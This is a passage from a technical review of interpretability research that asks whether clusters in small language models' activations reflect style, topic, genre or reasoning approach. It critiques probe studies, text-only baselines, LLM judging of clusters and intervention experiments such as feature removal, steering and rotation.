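where $C$ is the passage and $S$ is the style label, here the translation. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. If every passage appears in only one translation, $\alpha$ is 0 and content alone determines the label. If all passages appear in every translation, $\alpha$ is 1 and content gives no clue.

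Collections of novels have an $\alpha$ of 0, because Woolf never wrote her own version of *Silas Marner*. To find out what a classifier learns from such data, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, to distinguish two translations in chunks of five verses. Guessing would score 50%:

| Training passages | Accuracy with no shared test passages | Accuracy with all test passages shared |
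|---|---|---|
| None shared | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| All shared | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained without shared passages seemed excellent, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when content no longer predicted the label. It can't have succeeded by memorising passages, because every test passage was new. The likely cause is that the team divided the unshared passages among the translations in sequence, so each translation probably covered a different part of the Bible, with its own people, places and events. Novels by different authors also differ in these ways.

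Training on shared passages had a different effect on the classifier's internal vectors, which Liu and colleagues used to match two translations of the same passage. More than 70% of the matches were correct when no training passages were shared, but less than 10% were correct when all were shared. The classifier had apparently discarded much of the content once it no longer helped. Yet the first principal component accounted for over 94% of the variance in both cases, so a single axis would dominate a PCA plot whether the classifier had learned content or style.

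The size of the drop may not apply to probes on Llama, since fine-tuning changes a model's activations and a probe does not. The 86.7% result also shows that style alone can support high accuracy. Still, the experiment establishes that a model can score 95% on texts with separate content while having almost no transferable knowledge of style.

### From probes to clusters

Even if a probe detects only style, texts may not cluster by style in the model's activations. Sarfati and colleagues published a "map of style" in which the 13 books form visible groups and those by the same author overlap. But they made it from the 32 numbers in the probe's second-to-last layer, after training the probe to separate the books. The map therefore shows how the excerpts are grouped in the probe, and they could be much less clearly grouped in Llama's own activations.

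A second map does use Llama's activations, but it averages the excerpts of each book into a single point. It places Austen's novels close together and away from those of Woolf and Joyce. Like the gap between group averages, the distances on this map don't show how much the excerpts of different books overlap.

There is some evidence that authors differ partly along major directions of variation in the activations. For Eliot and Woolf, probe accuracy levelled off at about 16 leading principal components. The clusters could still be weak. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate because two groups lie 2.56 standard deviations apart along one of 16 directions, and the excerpts within each group vary equally in all 16. The silhouette score would be only about 0.09, and adding the remaining dimensions of the activations would lower it further.

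*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) ran k-means clustering on 53 English datasets with labels such as author, register (for example, formal or informal) and which language model wrote the text. It scored the results by V-measure, which is 100 when each cluster contains a single label and each label falls in a single cluster, and 0 when clusters and labels are unrelated.

| Representation | Clustering score | Probe accuracy on linguistic features |
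|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, last token | 3.8 | 45.8% |
| TF-IDF on short sequences of characters, words or parts of speech | 6.8 | 55.7% |
| Function-word counts | 7.2 | 38.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, average over tokens | 21.4 | 53.4% |
| STAR, trained to recognise authors | 25.9 | 49.9% |

OPT-1.3B is a GPT-style model about the same size as Llama 3.2 1B. Its activations clustered by style less well than simple counts of words like "the" and "of" did. Linear probes predicted properties of the writing from the same activations with 46% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among five levels. The activations therefore contained some of this information, but it had little influence on the clusters.

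These datasets don't include the novels from the probe experiment, and the probes in the table predicted linguistic features, not authors. The pooling rule may also have disadvantaged OPT, since Rivera Soto and colleagues used only its last token but averaged across DeBERTa's tokens. Testing both models with both rules would show how much this matters. Still, a text-only baseline that outperforms the activations is a strong reason not to infer style clusters from a successful probe.

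### Topic and style in French and English

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, compared style with topic by varying each separately. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's very short news items cover many subjects in one ironic style. GPT-4o rewrote each set to create the missing combinations:

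| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | Queneau's story rewritten in Fénéon's style | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon's items rewritten in Queneau's styles |

Each of the four combinations had 73 texts in French and 73 in English, for a total of 584. The team compared 12 text encoders rather than GPT-style models. Nine have public weights and roughly 30 to 560 million parameters, and the other three are commercial systems.

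They ran k-means with four clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the four combinations by averaging purity and normalised mutual information. On the full vectors, this average ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 in French and from 0.43 to 0.75 in English, depending on the encoder. The clusters therefore partly matched the combinations, but the match could come from topic, style or both.

Icard and colleagues separated the effects of topic and style by measuring how far the texts in each combination spread around their centre. Fénéon's originals, which cover many topics in one style, were more spread out than Queneau's texts, which cover one topic in many styles, for 9 of the 12 encoders in French and 11 in English. Topic therefore had the larger effect for most encoders, even though Queneau's styles are unusually varied.

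However, the measurements came from two-dimensional UMAP plots, which don't reliably preserve the sizes of groups. The team averaged 30 runs, which reduces random variation but not this distortion. They also focused on two dimensions because those plots confirmed their predictions best, although results with five and ten dimensions were similar but weaker.

The effect of style alone was less consistent. Queneau's originals should be more spread out than the versions rewritten in a single style, but in English, six encoders showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Length is a possible reason, because short texts tend to scatter more. The English prompt for the rewrites asked for fewer than 30 words, while the French one set no limit.

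Where style affected the spread, the measurable links were with surface features. The strongest correlations with Queneau's varied styles were 0.36 in French for measures of complexity and readability, and −0.25 in English for function words. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

A follow-up, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), tested 13 encoders on 1,248 texts. The texts included excerpts from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, along with 96 versions of another bus story by Stéphane Tufféry. Three language models rewrote every version in each author's style, keeping the topic the same. Style was again weakly linked to spread. The frequency of named entities, such as people and places, often correlated most strongly with spread, at 0.13 to 0.21 for the original authors and 0.12 to 0.18 for the imitations.

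A classifier using only sequences of three to five characters, with no language model, identified the author of an original excerpt 96.6% of the time. It assigned 66.4% of the rewritten bus stories to the intended author, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The drop may be due partly to poor imitation and partly to names and subjects that the classifier had learned from the novels.

The k-means results in *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* are difficult to interpret. The paper reports purity for three groups: Tufféry's texts, the other originals and the rewrites. Purity can't be lower than 0.69, however badly the clusters match the groups, because the rewrites make up 69% of all texts. Twelve of the 13 reported scores are lower, so they can't be purity as usually defined.

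### Genre

Genres differ more visibly than authors do. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Mistral-7B's activations encode the genre of a "chunk", usually a paragraph. With 7 billion parameters, the model serves only as a comparison for small models. Mistral generated texts from 669 prompts, and GPT-4 divided the texts into chunks and labelled each as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code.

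Probes that predicted genre from the average activation of each chunk reached an F1 score of 0.98 on one collection of texts. F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the texts in a genre and rarely assigns others to it. The best score was 0.71 on a second collection, made up of real web pages in eight categories, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs. Probes on a version of Mistral with random weights did worse on both collections, so training had made genre easier to decode.

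The trained model may simply represent formatting more clearly than the random one. Code has brackets and semicolons, instructions often come as numbered steps, and speech may have quotation marks. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues did not report a word-count baseline or match the chunks for length.

The plots show fairly distinct groups for the generated texts and almost complete overlap for the web pages, even though probes could partly distinguish the web categories. But the plots use vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a separate model trained to compare texts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Mistral's own activations cluster by genre.

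## Comparing activation clusters with clusters of the text itself

A text-only baseline repeats an experiment on the words alone to test whether the activations add anything to the text. If the activations produce different groups from word counts or a separate text encoder, the activations may encode meaning, but the difference could also have several more ordinary explanations.

### What a baseline can show

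When TF-IDF reproduces the activation clusters, vocabulary is enough to explain them. When a text encoder reproduces them, both models may well encode meaning, because the encoder is itself a trained transformer. In that case, the clusters are not specific to the model under study.

Word counts can be almost as good as activations for detecting a property of a text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the two at detecting answers that flatter the user, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TF-IDF, a weighted word count, scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the activation probes for Gemma 3 12B and 0.03 to 0.08 lower for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of what the probes detected could therefore have been wording.

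A larger gap is harder to interpret. With scikit-learn's default settings, TF-IDF ignores word order, punctuation and one-character words, so it would turn `2 + 2` into an all-zero vector. It also keeps no direct record of length. Activations that reflect any of these properties could outperform TF-IDF without encoding meaning. Activation clusters can also differ from text clusters simply because they are noisier.

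In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) recorded the activation at the end of each of 784 factual questions, before the model began its answer. In a PCA plot of the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the questions that the model went on to refuse form a separate group. All the refused questions concerned events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all questions of that kind name a year, so the wording might explain the group.

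Kazei trained a probe to distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and compared it with four baselines that used only the question and its labels. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, and 9.6 points more accurate when all the questions concerned recent events. Kazei then converted the probe's direction into scores for tokens. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", and the refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe therefore beat the baselines largely because the activations encoded the first word of the answer.

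### Approach and topic in mathematics

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* applied a text-only baseline to clusters rather than probes. Eight models each solved 3,800 problems from five collections. Two have 1.5 billion parameters and the other six have 7 to 14 billion, so most of the evidence comes from larger models.

The researchers ran each solution through the model that wrote it and recorded three numbers for every module, or component, of the model. Two measure the average size of the module's activations. The third multiplies that size by how strongly the prediction error depends on the module's weights. They scaled the resulting vectors to length 1, reduced them to 20 dimensions and ran k-means, choosing between 5 and 12 clusters by silhouette score. Each model and collection had its own clustering. They then put TF-IDF vectors of the same solutions through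 the same steps:

| Clusters made from | ARI with topic labels | Clusters with over 70% of texts from one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Solution text (TF-IDF) | 0.38 | 81.8% |
| Internal measurements | 0.10 | 36.9% |

Both methods produced 225 clusters in total, so the number of clusters doesn't explain the difference. The paper concludes that the text is organised by topic, while the model's computation is organised by approach. An approach here is the pattern of steps that solves a problem, such as checking every case in turn.

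One collection, the school word problems of GSM8K, has only one topic label, so all 43 of its activation clusters count as topic-pure. Without them, the share of topic-pure clusters drops from 36.9% to 22.0%. The ARI for GSM8K is also always zero. If the reported ARI values are averages over all 40 combinations of model and collection, the other collections would average about 0.13 for activation clusters and 0.48 for text clusters, a slightly larger gap than the reported one.

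Random clusters would also have a low ARI with topic, so the researchers needed separate evidence that their clusters were real. In all 40 combinations, the k-means clusters had a higher silhouette score than each of 200 random groupings of the same sizes. But k-means would produce this result even on an evenly spread cloud of points.

### How the judges were controlled

The evidence that the clusters reflect the approach a solution takes comes mainly from two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which judged the clusters independently. For each cluster, they read the five solutions nearest its centre. A cluster passed if at least four of the five followed one specific approach, and a label that only restated the topic didn't count. Claude passed 82% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 passed 77%.

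As a control, the judges assessed 80 sets of five solutions drawn at random from the other clusters of the same collection. They passed only 6% and 11% of these, so they were not finding common approaches indiscriminately.

However, the judges never assessed the TF-IDF clusters. Five solutions near the centre of a TF-IDF cluster share much of their wording, and they might share an approach as often as five from an activation cluster. The judges also recognised the approaches from the written solutions alone, so a better text encoder than TF-IDF might have grouped the solutions by approach too.

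The five solutions are a small part of each cluster, which contained 240 on average in MATH, a collection of competition problems. One published example includes problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, and the paper describes all five solutions as turning constraints into equations and eliminating variables. That description fits four of them well, but the fifth counts digits and ends with a divisibility condition, so the label fits only loosely even for a cluster chosen as an illustration.

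The two sets of vectors are also mismatched, because TF-IDF records which words occur, while the internal measurements record the size of the activations but not their direction. Two solutions could have activations at right angles to each other and still get identical measurements. The low ARI therefore doesn't show that ordinary activations contain no information about topic, which could be encoded mainly in their direction.

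Solution length is another possible explanation, and the paper reports no control for it. The third measurement depends on an error averaged over the whole solution. Averaging cancels some of the variation between tokens, so the measurement could be smaller for long solutions. Checking many cases takes more text than multiplying two numbers, so clusters based partly on length could look like clusters based on approach.

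### Asking for a different approach

The researchers also tested whether changing the approach moves a solution to another cluster. They took 50 problems, wrote two paraphrases of each, and added prompts that requested particular approaches. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72% of the paraphrases were in the same cluster as the original prompt. The prompts requesting particular approaches were in at least two clusters for 64% of the problems.

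These two figures aren't directly comparable, because a set of prompts is more likely to split up than a single prompt is to move. If asking for a different approach had no more effect than paraphrasing, and each prompt independently had a 72% chance of staying in place, two prompts would split up a little over 40% of the time and three about 60%. Each problem had 2.6 approach prompts on average, so 64% is only slightly more than rewording alone might produce.

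The other 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, did somewhat better, with 76% of its paraphrases staying in the same cluster and its approach prompts splitting up for 68% of the problems. The evidence from Ministral-8B is much clearer, with figures of 82% and 94%. But even those splits could reflect wording, because a new approach also changes the words of the solution. Running TF-IDF on the same solutions would show whether the text clusters shift just as often.

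The study clusters each collection separately, which avoids the common problem of mistaking differences between datasets for differences in what is being studied. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three different datasets. Probes on Qwen3-14B distinguished them perfectly, but accuracy fell to chance after they regressed out the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They attribute the whole separation to format. Their design can't establish this, because each dataset supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the effect of the dataset would also remove any real difference in reasoning.

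### Reasoning modes in Llama 3.2 3B

*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a post on an online forum, describes three experimental runs on a similar question in a single small model, Llama 3.2 3B. In each run, the system prompt told the model to reason in one of five ways about everyday topics, such as how to ride a bike. A classifier then used the model's internal features to predict which of the five ways the prompt had specified. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

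The features covered next-token probabilities, attention patterns, the residual stream, and changes in the KV cache, where the model stores information about earlier tokens for later ones to use. The author tightened the controls from run to run:

| Run | Modes | Internal features | Text-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analytical, creative, uncertain, confident, emotional | 76% | 60% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
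| 2 | Structured, associative, deliberative, compressed, pedagogical | 93% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 3 | Linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive, dialectical | About 70% | 68% (TF-IDF) |

In the second run, most of the modes could be identified from headings and other formatting, so the third run required flowing paragraphs in every mode. Accuracy fell, and a simple word count was almost as accurate as the internal features.

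The scores varied widely between modes. For Socratic reasoning, the internal classifier scored 65%, TF-IDF 45% and Claude 28%. For contrastive reasoning, TF-IDF scored 95% and the internal classifier only 60%, because words such as "however" identified the mode. Claude's low score is weak evidence that the text lacked the information, since the internal classifier was trained on labelled examples and Claude was given none.

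Because of the near tie with TF-IDF, the author ran another comparison, training a small neural network to project the texts into a space where those in the same mode lie close together. Tested on topics left out of training, the network scored 78% with internal features, 48% with vectors from the text encoder MiniLM, and 14% with TF-IDF.

The TF-IDF baseline's 14% accuracy is below the 20% expected by chance, but the gap is well within ordinary variation. The post mentions 18 Socratic texts, which suggests about 90 texts in total. Guessing would then get 18 right on average, and the baseline got about 13. The projection therefore learned nothing useful from TF-IDF, although it fitted the training texts perfectly. This is typical of a flexible network trained on a few dozen texts with a separate dimension for every word.

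The collapse may have come from the projection rather than the new topics. In a reply to a comment, the author says that the original classifier was also tested only on topics absent from its training. If the TF-IDF classifier was tested the same way, word counts had already scored 68% on new topics, and the projection caused the fall to 14%. The fairer comparison would then be 78% against 68%, a gap of about nine texts. The 78% is probably a little high, because the author had kept only the most successful fifth of the features after earlier tests on the same run.

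The projection also limits what we can conclude about clusters from the result. Before training, the silhouette score for mode was close to zero, and linear projections made it negative. The neural network raised it to 0.18, but it was trained on the mode labels. In the original features, distances between texts correlated at 0.40 with distances based on their content, and the author acknowledges that topic explained more of the variation than mode did. The claim that the signal is "orthogonal" to content therefore applies only to the projected features.

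### The prompt swap and the comments

The classifier might have detected the instruction stored in the KV cache rather than how the model carried it out. A test of this combined a Socratic system prompt with a user request for linear exposition. The model followed the user, and the classifier could not distinguish the results from ordinary linear texts.

This is good evidence that the classifier wasn't just detecting the system prompt. But it can't separate the model's processing from the wording of its output, because the swapped texts also read like linear exposition, and a text-only classifier would probably have labeled them linear too. A stricter test would run one fixed text through the model under both system prompts, so that any difference in activations would have to come from the prompts.

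A commenter on the post said the accuracy figures were hard to interpret without a clearer description of the prompts. If the author had simply trained a classifier on a model's internals to distinguish two kinds of prompt, the commenter did not see how it could find anything independent of meaning. The author replied that topic could not reveal the mode because every topic appeared in all five modes, and also cited the prompt swap and the failure of text-based methods.

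The first part of this reply answers the objection for topic. The second part is weaker because its figures for Claude (28%) and TF-IDF (45%) come from Socratic reasoning, the mode most favourable to the author's case. Over all five modes, TF-IDF was within two points of the internal features.

Length remains a possible confound, since a request for flowing paragraphs doesn't fix their length. *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* shows how much length can affect results from cache features in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After a standard linear correction for length, 9 of 16 comparisons between personas were significant, but all 9 fell to about chance when the correction allowed length to have a different effect in each group. A separate measure, based on the shape of the cache's variation rather than its size, still changed with the strength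 of the persona. Some cache effects may therefore be real, but a single correction for length isn't enough to establish them.

### Style axes from repeated sampling

Another way to keep topic from dominating is to compare many answers to the same prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had a model answer each of 20 prompts 30 times, with enough randomness to vary the wording. They averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer and took the first two principal components. Their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, is slightly too large to count as small here, but they also tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B.

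To name a component, the researchers pushed the activations in each direction along it while the model wrote new answers. Llama 3 8B then labeled the difference between the two resulting texts with one word, such as "formality". Eight people also listed the style controls they wanted for each prompt. For Qwen3.5-4B, an average of 72.8% of the labels matched something on these lists over nine repetitions, one of which had a match rate of 62.5%.

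For the text-only baseline, Mallavarapu and Gu ran PCA on vectors from the sentence encoder mpnet. Only 38.4% of the labels matched, and the components mostly tracked response length and vocabulary overlap. The main differences between answers to one prompt therefore seem to correspond more closely to style in Qwen than in mpnet.

The naming step may account for part of the gap. An mpnet component can't steer Qwen, so the baseline couldn't use steering to produce exaggerated examples of each extreme. The labelling instructions were also to name a stylistic difference, so almost any pair of texts would get a style label. With eight people making about four requests each, a common label like "formality" had a good chance of matching one of the roughly 31 requests. Testing random directions in Qwen's activations would show how often labels match by chance.

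The result also depends on the model. DeepSeek-7B-Chat scored 35.3%, slightly below the text-only baseline, and its leading components mainly reflected structure and formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not control for length in the activations either. In their published example of a formality axis, the informal message has 40 words and the formal one has more than 70, so the axis may partly reflect length.

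### What makes a baseline fair

For a fair comparison, a text baseline needs access to the same text as the activations. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) classified passages of mathematical solutions by their function, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. A classifier using Qwen3-8B activations scored 0.937, and the best classifier using word counts scored 0.849. But activations within a passage also depend on everything before it, which a classifier given only the passage lacks. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes only slightly outperformed a TF-IDF classifier before a model reasoned, but outperformed it by much more afterwards. The TF-IDF classifier used only the input, so adding the written reasoning might narrow the gap.

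The activations and the text also need equal tuning and enough training data. Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for each probe, which slightly favours the activations even when they contain no signal. This matters when gaps are small, such as the advantage of 3 points or less that Kazei found in predicting correct answers with Qwen3-1.7B. *Why2Speak* avoided the problem by choosing layers on the training data alone. The amount of data can matter more than the choice of layer. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF scored 0.836 at detecting toxic text with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

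The same standard should also apply to activation clusters and text clusters. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) dismissed clusters from a text encoder because their silhouette scores were below 0.25, a conventional threshold for meaningful structure. The internal clusters in the mathematics study averaged 0.204, so they would also fall below that threshold.

Topics in the test set should be new to both methods, and some of the wording should point to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues did this in *Structured but Silent* (2026) for probes that predict what kind of tool a request requires, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They reserved five subject areas for testing and gave the baselines the same 1,600 training examples as the probes. They also wrote 220 misleading requests, including one that asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists. The title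 suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the number. On the misleading requests, the probes beat the best text-only baseline by 20 to 24 points. Jeong's team ran a similar check on passages containing vocabulary typical of a different function, and the activations from Qwen3-8B still scored 0.919. Ordinary word cues can't easily explain either result.

Finally, the text encoder has to be strong enough for the task. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports 73% accuracy for the encoder BGE and 47% for weighted word counts (TF-IDF) on one set of texts about states of mind, so a model can beat word counts by a wide margin without beating a good encoder. MiniLM has about 22 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.2 3B, and it was trained to match texts by content rather than style or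 reasoning. An encoder trained to recognise authors would be a better baseline for style.

For the Llama experiment, the best comparison might be to have another language model of the same size, such as Qwen2.5-3B, read the texts that Llama wrote. If Qwen's activations distinguished the reasoning modes equally well, any capable reader could get the information from the text. If they did much worse with equal tuning, the difference would be better evidence of something specific to how Llama produced the text.

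## Whether the model uses the clusters

Texts can cluster by topic in a model's activations even if topic has no influence on the output. In the silhouette example, suppose the later layers respond only to the vertical coordinate, which represents form. The four texts would still cluster by topic, and the plot would look the same as it would if the later layers responded only to topic. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change an activation and check whether the output changes.

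### How an intervention works

The model processes a text up to some layer, the researchers alter an activation there, and the remaining layers continue from the altered version. Researchers can replace the activation with one from another text, set an SAE feature to zero, or add a vector that moves the activation towards another cluster (steering). They then compare the next-token predictions with the original ones. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the most likely token changes. KL divergence also registers smaller changes:

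$$D = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ before the intervention and $Q(v)$ its probability afterwards.

An output can also change because the intervention damaged the activation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies a model with 160 million parameters, uses two replacements to separate the effect of damage from the effect of content. One inserts the activation from a prompt that differs only in a name, and the other inserts a random vector of the same length. If only the first shifts the model towards the new name, damage can't be the reason. An equivalent test for topic clusters would be to replace an activation from a football text with either one from a cooking text or a random vector, and compare the outputs.

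### Removing features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

The follow-up to the matched-sentence experiment, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, included an intervention. The researcher set the selective features for each combination of category and form to zero, at each of four layers. Removing random features and features from other categories served as controls. The output changed in a minority of conditions:

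| Prompts | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Other categories | 3 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

If the criterion was a significance test at the 5% level, about two of each model's 44 conditions would pass by chance. A few effects were too large to be explained by chance, though each language had only 12 prompts. Removing the German feature at layer 10 changed GPT-2's most likely token on about seven prompts (58%), and removing the Spanish feature at layer 37 changed Gemma's on about 11 (91%). Removing the formal English feature almost never changed the most likely token at any layer.

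The mathematics results reveal little about how GPT-2 does arithmetic, because GPT-2 had already failed every problem in an easier test. Removing a feature probably replaced one wrong answer with another.

The language results are also ambiguous. For the Spanish prompt "Madrid es la capital de", the expected answer was "España". A change to "Spain" would mean that the feature controls the language of the answer, and a change to "Francia" that it affects the content. The flip rate counts both changes equally. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that shuffling the words of a text hardly changed which features were associated with its language, and concluded that such features mainly reflect regularities in the tokens. This makes it more plausible that the feature controls the language of the answer.

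### Why removing one feature doesn't test a topic cluster

The removed features were selective for form, whereas the topic clusters appeared in the full set of 24,576 feature values. Removing one feature hardly moves a text. In the earlier example of two texts that share many weak features but no strong ones, deleting one of the first text's strong features raises their cosine similarity from 0.62 to 0.65, so the text moves slightly closer to the rest of its topic cluster.

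The model may still be using the cluster even if the output stays the same, and if the output does change, the model may be using only surface features.

A direct test would be to take the activation of a football text, subtract the average activation of the football texts, and add the average activation of the cooking texts, with the two sets matched in form and length. If the model uses the difference between the averages, words such as "oven" should become more likely. The control would be to add a vector of the same magnitude, computed from the difference between the averages of two random halves of the collection.

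### Stable regions

A cluster would matter more if the output changed when an activation crossed its edge. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such edges by moving an activation gradually from one prompt to another. They took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, $A$ and $B$, and measured

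$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

where $F(X)$ is the final-layer activation that the model produces from $X$, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed near either end and jumped in between. The team called the flat parts stable regions.

In tests of Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. With random weights, the output changed almost evenly along the whole path, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the regions.

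Janiak and colleagues suggested that prompts with similar meanings share a region, but they tested only three similar and three dissimilar pairs, on Qwen2-0.5B. One similar pair ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". One dissimilar pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". The two house prompts have the same topic but differ in what can follow, since "very" calls for an adjective and "in" does not. The regions therefore seem to follow next-token predictions more than topics.

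The similar pairs are also weak evidence of a shared region. The output changed at a nearly constant rate between the two members of each pair, but the plots show each change as a share of the total, and nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether these flat areas end sooner in some directions than in others. They rotated an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction until the change in a late layer passed a threshold. Some directions came from matched prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others were principal components or random directions.

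They also rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. If only the size of a change matters, an even mixture passes the threshold as soon as a pure direction does. If the model is especially sensitive to the pure directions, the mixture has to go further. For two equally sensitive directions, the sine of the angle has to be larger by a factor of

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

where $p = 2$ means no special sensitivity. The concept directions had a $p$ of about 2.3, which makes the factor 1.05. Random directions and principal components stayed close to 2.

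The effect is small, but it matters for cluster plots because the models in this test showed extra sensitivity to the concept directions but not to the axes of a PCA plot. Only one of the six models, Qwen3-1.7B, is small. The concepts included verb tense, register and programming language as well as wealth and gender, so the sensitivity isn't specific to meaning.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a related pattern in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two activations from real text usually had a barrier between them, where the layers pushed nearby points apart, but artificial activations with the same mean and covariance did not. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving a single token's activation across a barrier into the area typical of refusals made the model refuse a harmless request. This is good evidence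 that crossing some boundaries changes behaviour. But the barriers also appeared between randomly chosen activations, so they don't show that the areas correspond to topics.

### Rotating the residual stream

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, rotated whole activations in two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They compared this with lengthening or shortening the activations, and matched the two changes for size. Rotating an activation $h$ by an angle $\theta$ moves it a distance of

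$$\delta = \lVert h \rVert \sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}$$

They changed the activation of every token at each of eight middle layers. In Pythia-410M, rotations with $\delta = 5$ raised the prediction error from 4.11 to 7.86, while equally large changes in length raised it to 4.81. For an activation of typical length 20, one such rotation leaves a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. An activation could therefore stay well inside its cluster while the model's predictions became much worse, although the damage built up over eight layers.

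An activation's length mattered more for grammar than its direction. Changing the length reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, while rotating the activation reduced it by 1.6. Yet a probe could identify a word's part of speech with 82% accuracy from the direction and only 30% from the length. Clusters based on cosine similarity ignore length, so they would miss whatever the model uses it for.

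These results don't extend to all small models. In TinyLlama-1.1B, small changes in the length of activation vectors increased the prediction error about five times as much as rotations did. The rotations were also in random directions, so although they show that direction matters in Pythia, they don't show that topic does.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, rotated selected parts of the residual stream instead. None of the 18 models in the study is small: they range from 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first set aside the direction of the token that the model was about to predict. PCA then divided the rest into groups of directions, according to how much they varied between prompts. In ten of the models, Guda scrambled one group at a time while the model continued a story:

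| Scrambled directions | Unchanged tokens before the first difference | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variation | 1.2 | 42.3% |
| Second largest | 5.6 | 8.8% |
| Third largest | 6.5 | 6.5% |

Scrambling 12 random directions changed the kind of response in only 1.5% of outputs. The directions that dominate a PCA plot can therefore have a strong and immediate effect, at least in large models.

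How well a group of directions clustered the prompts did not reliably predict the effect of scrambling it. In the third group, prompts from the same category were usually further apart than prompts from different categories, but scrambling this group had about the same effect as scrambling the second. The contrast Guda draws between geometry and behaviour is weaker than it seems, because the second group also failed to cluster the story prompts in some models.

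Guda also found that models can undo a disturbance. A single early rotation turned one component by about 102 degrees, but in the seven models with a standard dense design, the component returned to within 2 degrees of its original direction by the next-to-last layer. Removing a feature at an early layer might have no effect for the same reason.

### Steering emotion in Gemma 3 1B

A 2026 experiment on Gemma 3 1B comes closer to testing the axes of a cluster plot in a small model. The researcher had the model write two stories about each of 12 emotions without naming it, then averaged the layer 13 activations for each emotion. The first principal component of the 12 averages separated happy from sad and accounted for 36% of their variance. The second separated excited from calm and accounted for 19%. When the researcher added either direction to the activations as the model continued a neutral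 prompt, the tone of the text changed.

The model's output therefore depends on these directions, but it is less clear that they represent emotion. Each emotion's average comes from two stories, so it also reflects the characters and events in them. Forbidding the word "sad" doesn't exclude words such as "funeral" and "tears", so the first direction could partly reflect a difference in vocabulary. The researcher didn't report a control using random directions of the same length.

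The main measurement was also partly circular because it compared the model's activations with the direction the researcher had added, so some increase in similarity was almost guaranteed. Removing the happy–sad direction should have left a cosine similarity of zero with it, but the reported value rose to 0.73. Subtracting an average before measuring could explain this, but it makes the numbers hard to interpret. A better test would be to have readers rate the texts without knowing which direction had been added.

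### Clusters of circuits

Another approach is to cluster prompts by the parts of the model that produce the answer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this for GPT-2 Small and two larger models in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A circuit is a subset of the connections between a model's components that can perform a task without the rest. For each prompt, the team estimated how much every connection contributed to the answer. They then reduced these estimates to 20 dimensions with PCA and grouped the prompts with k-means.

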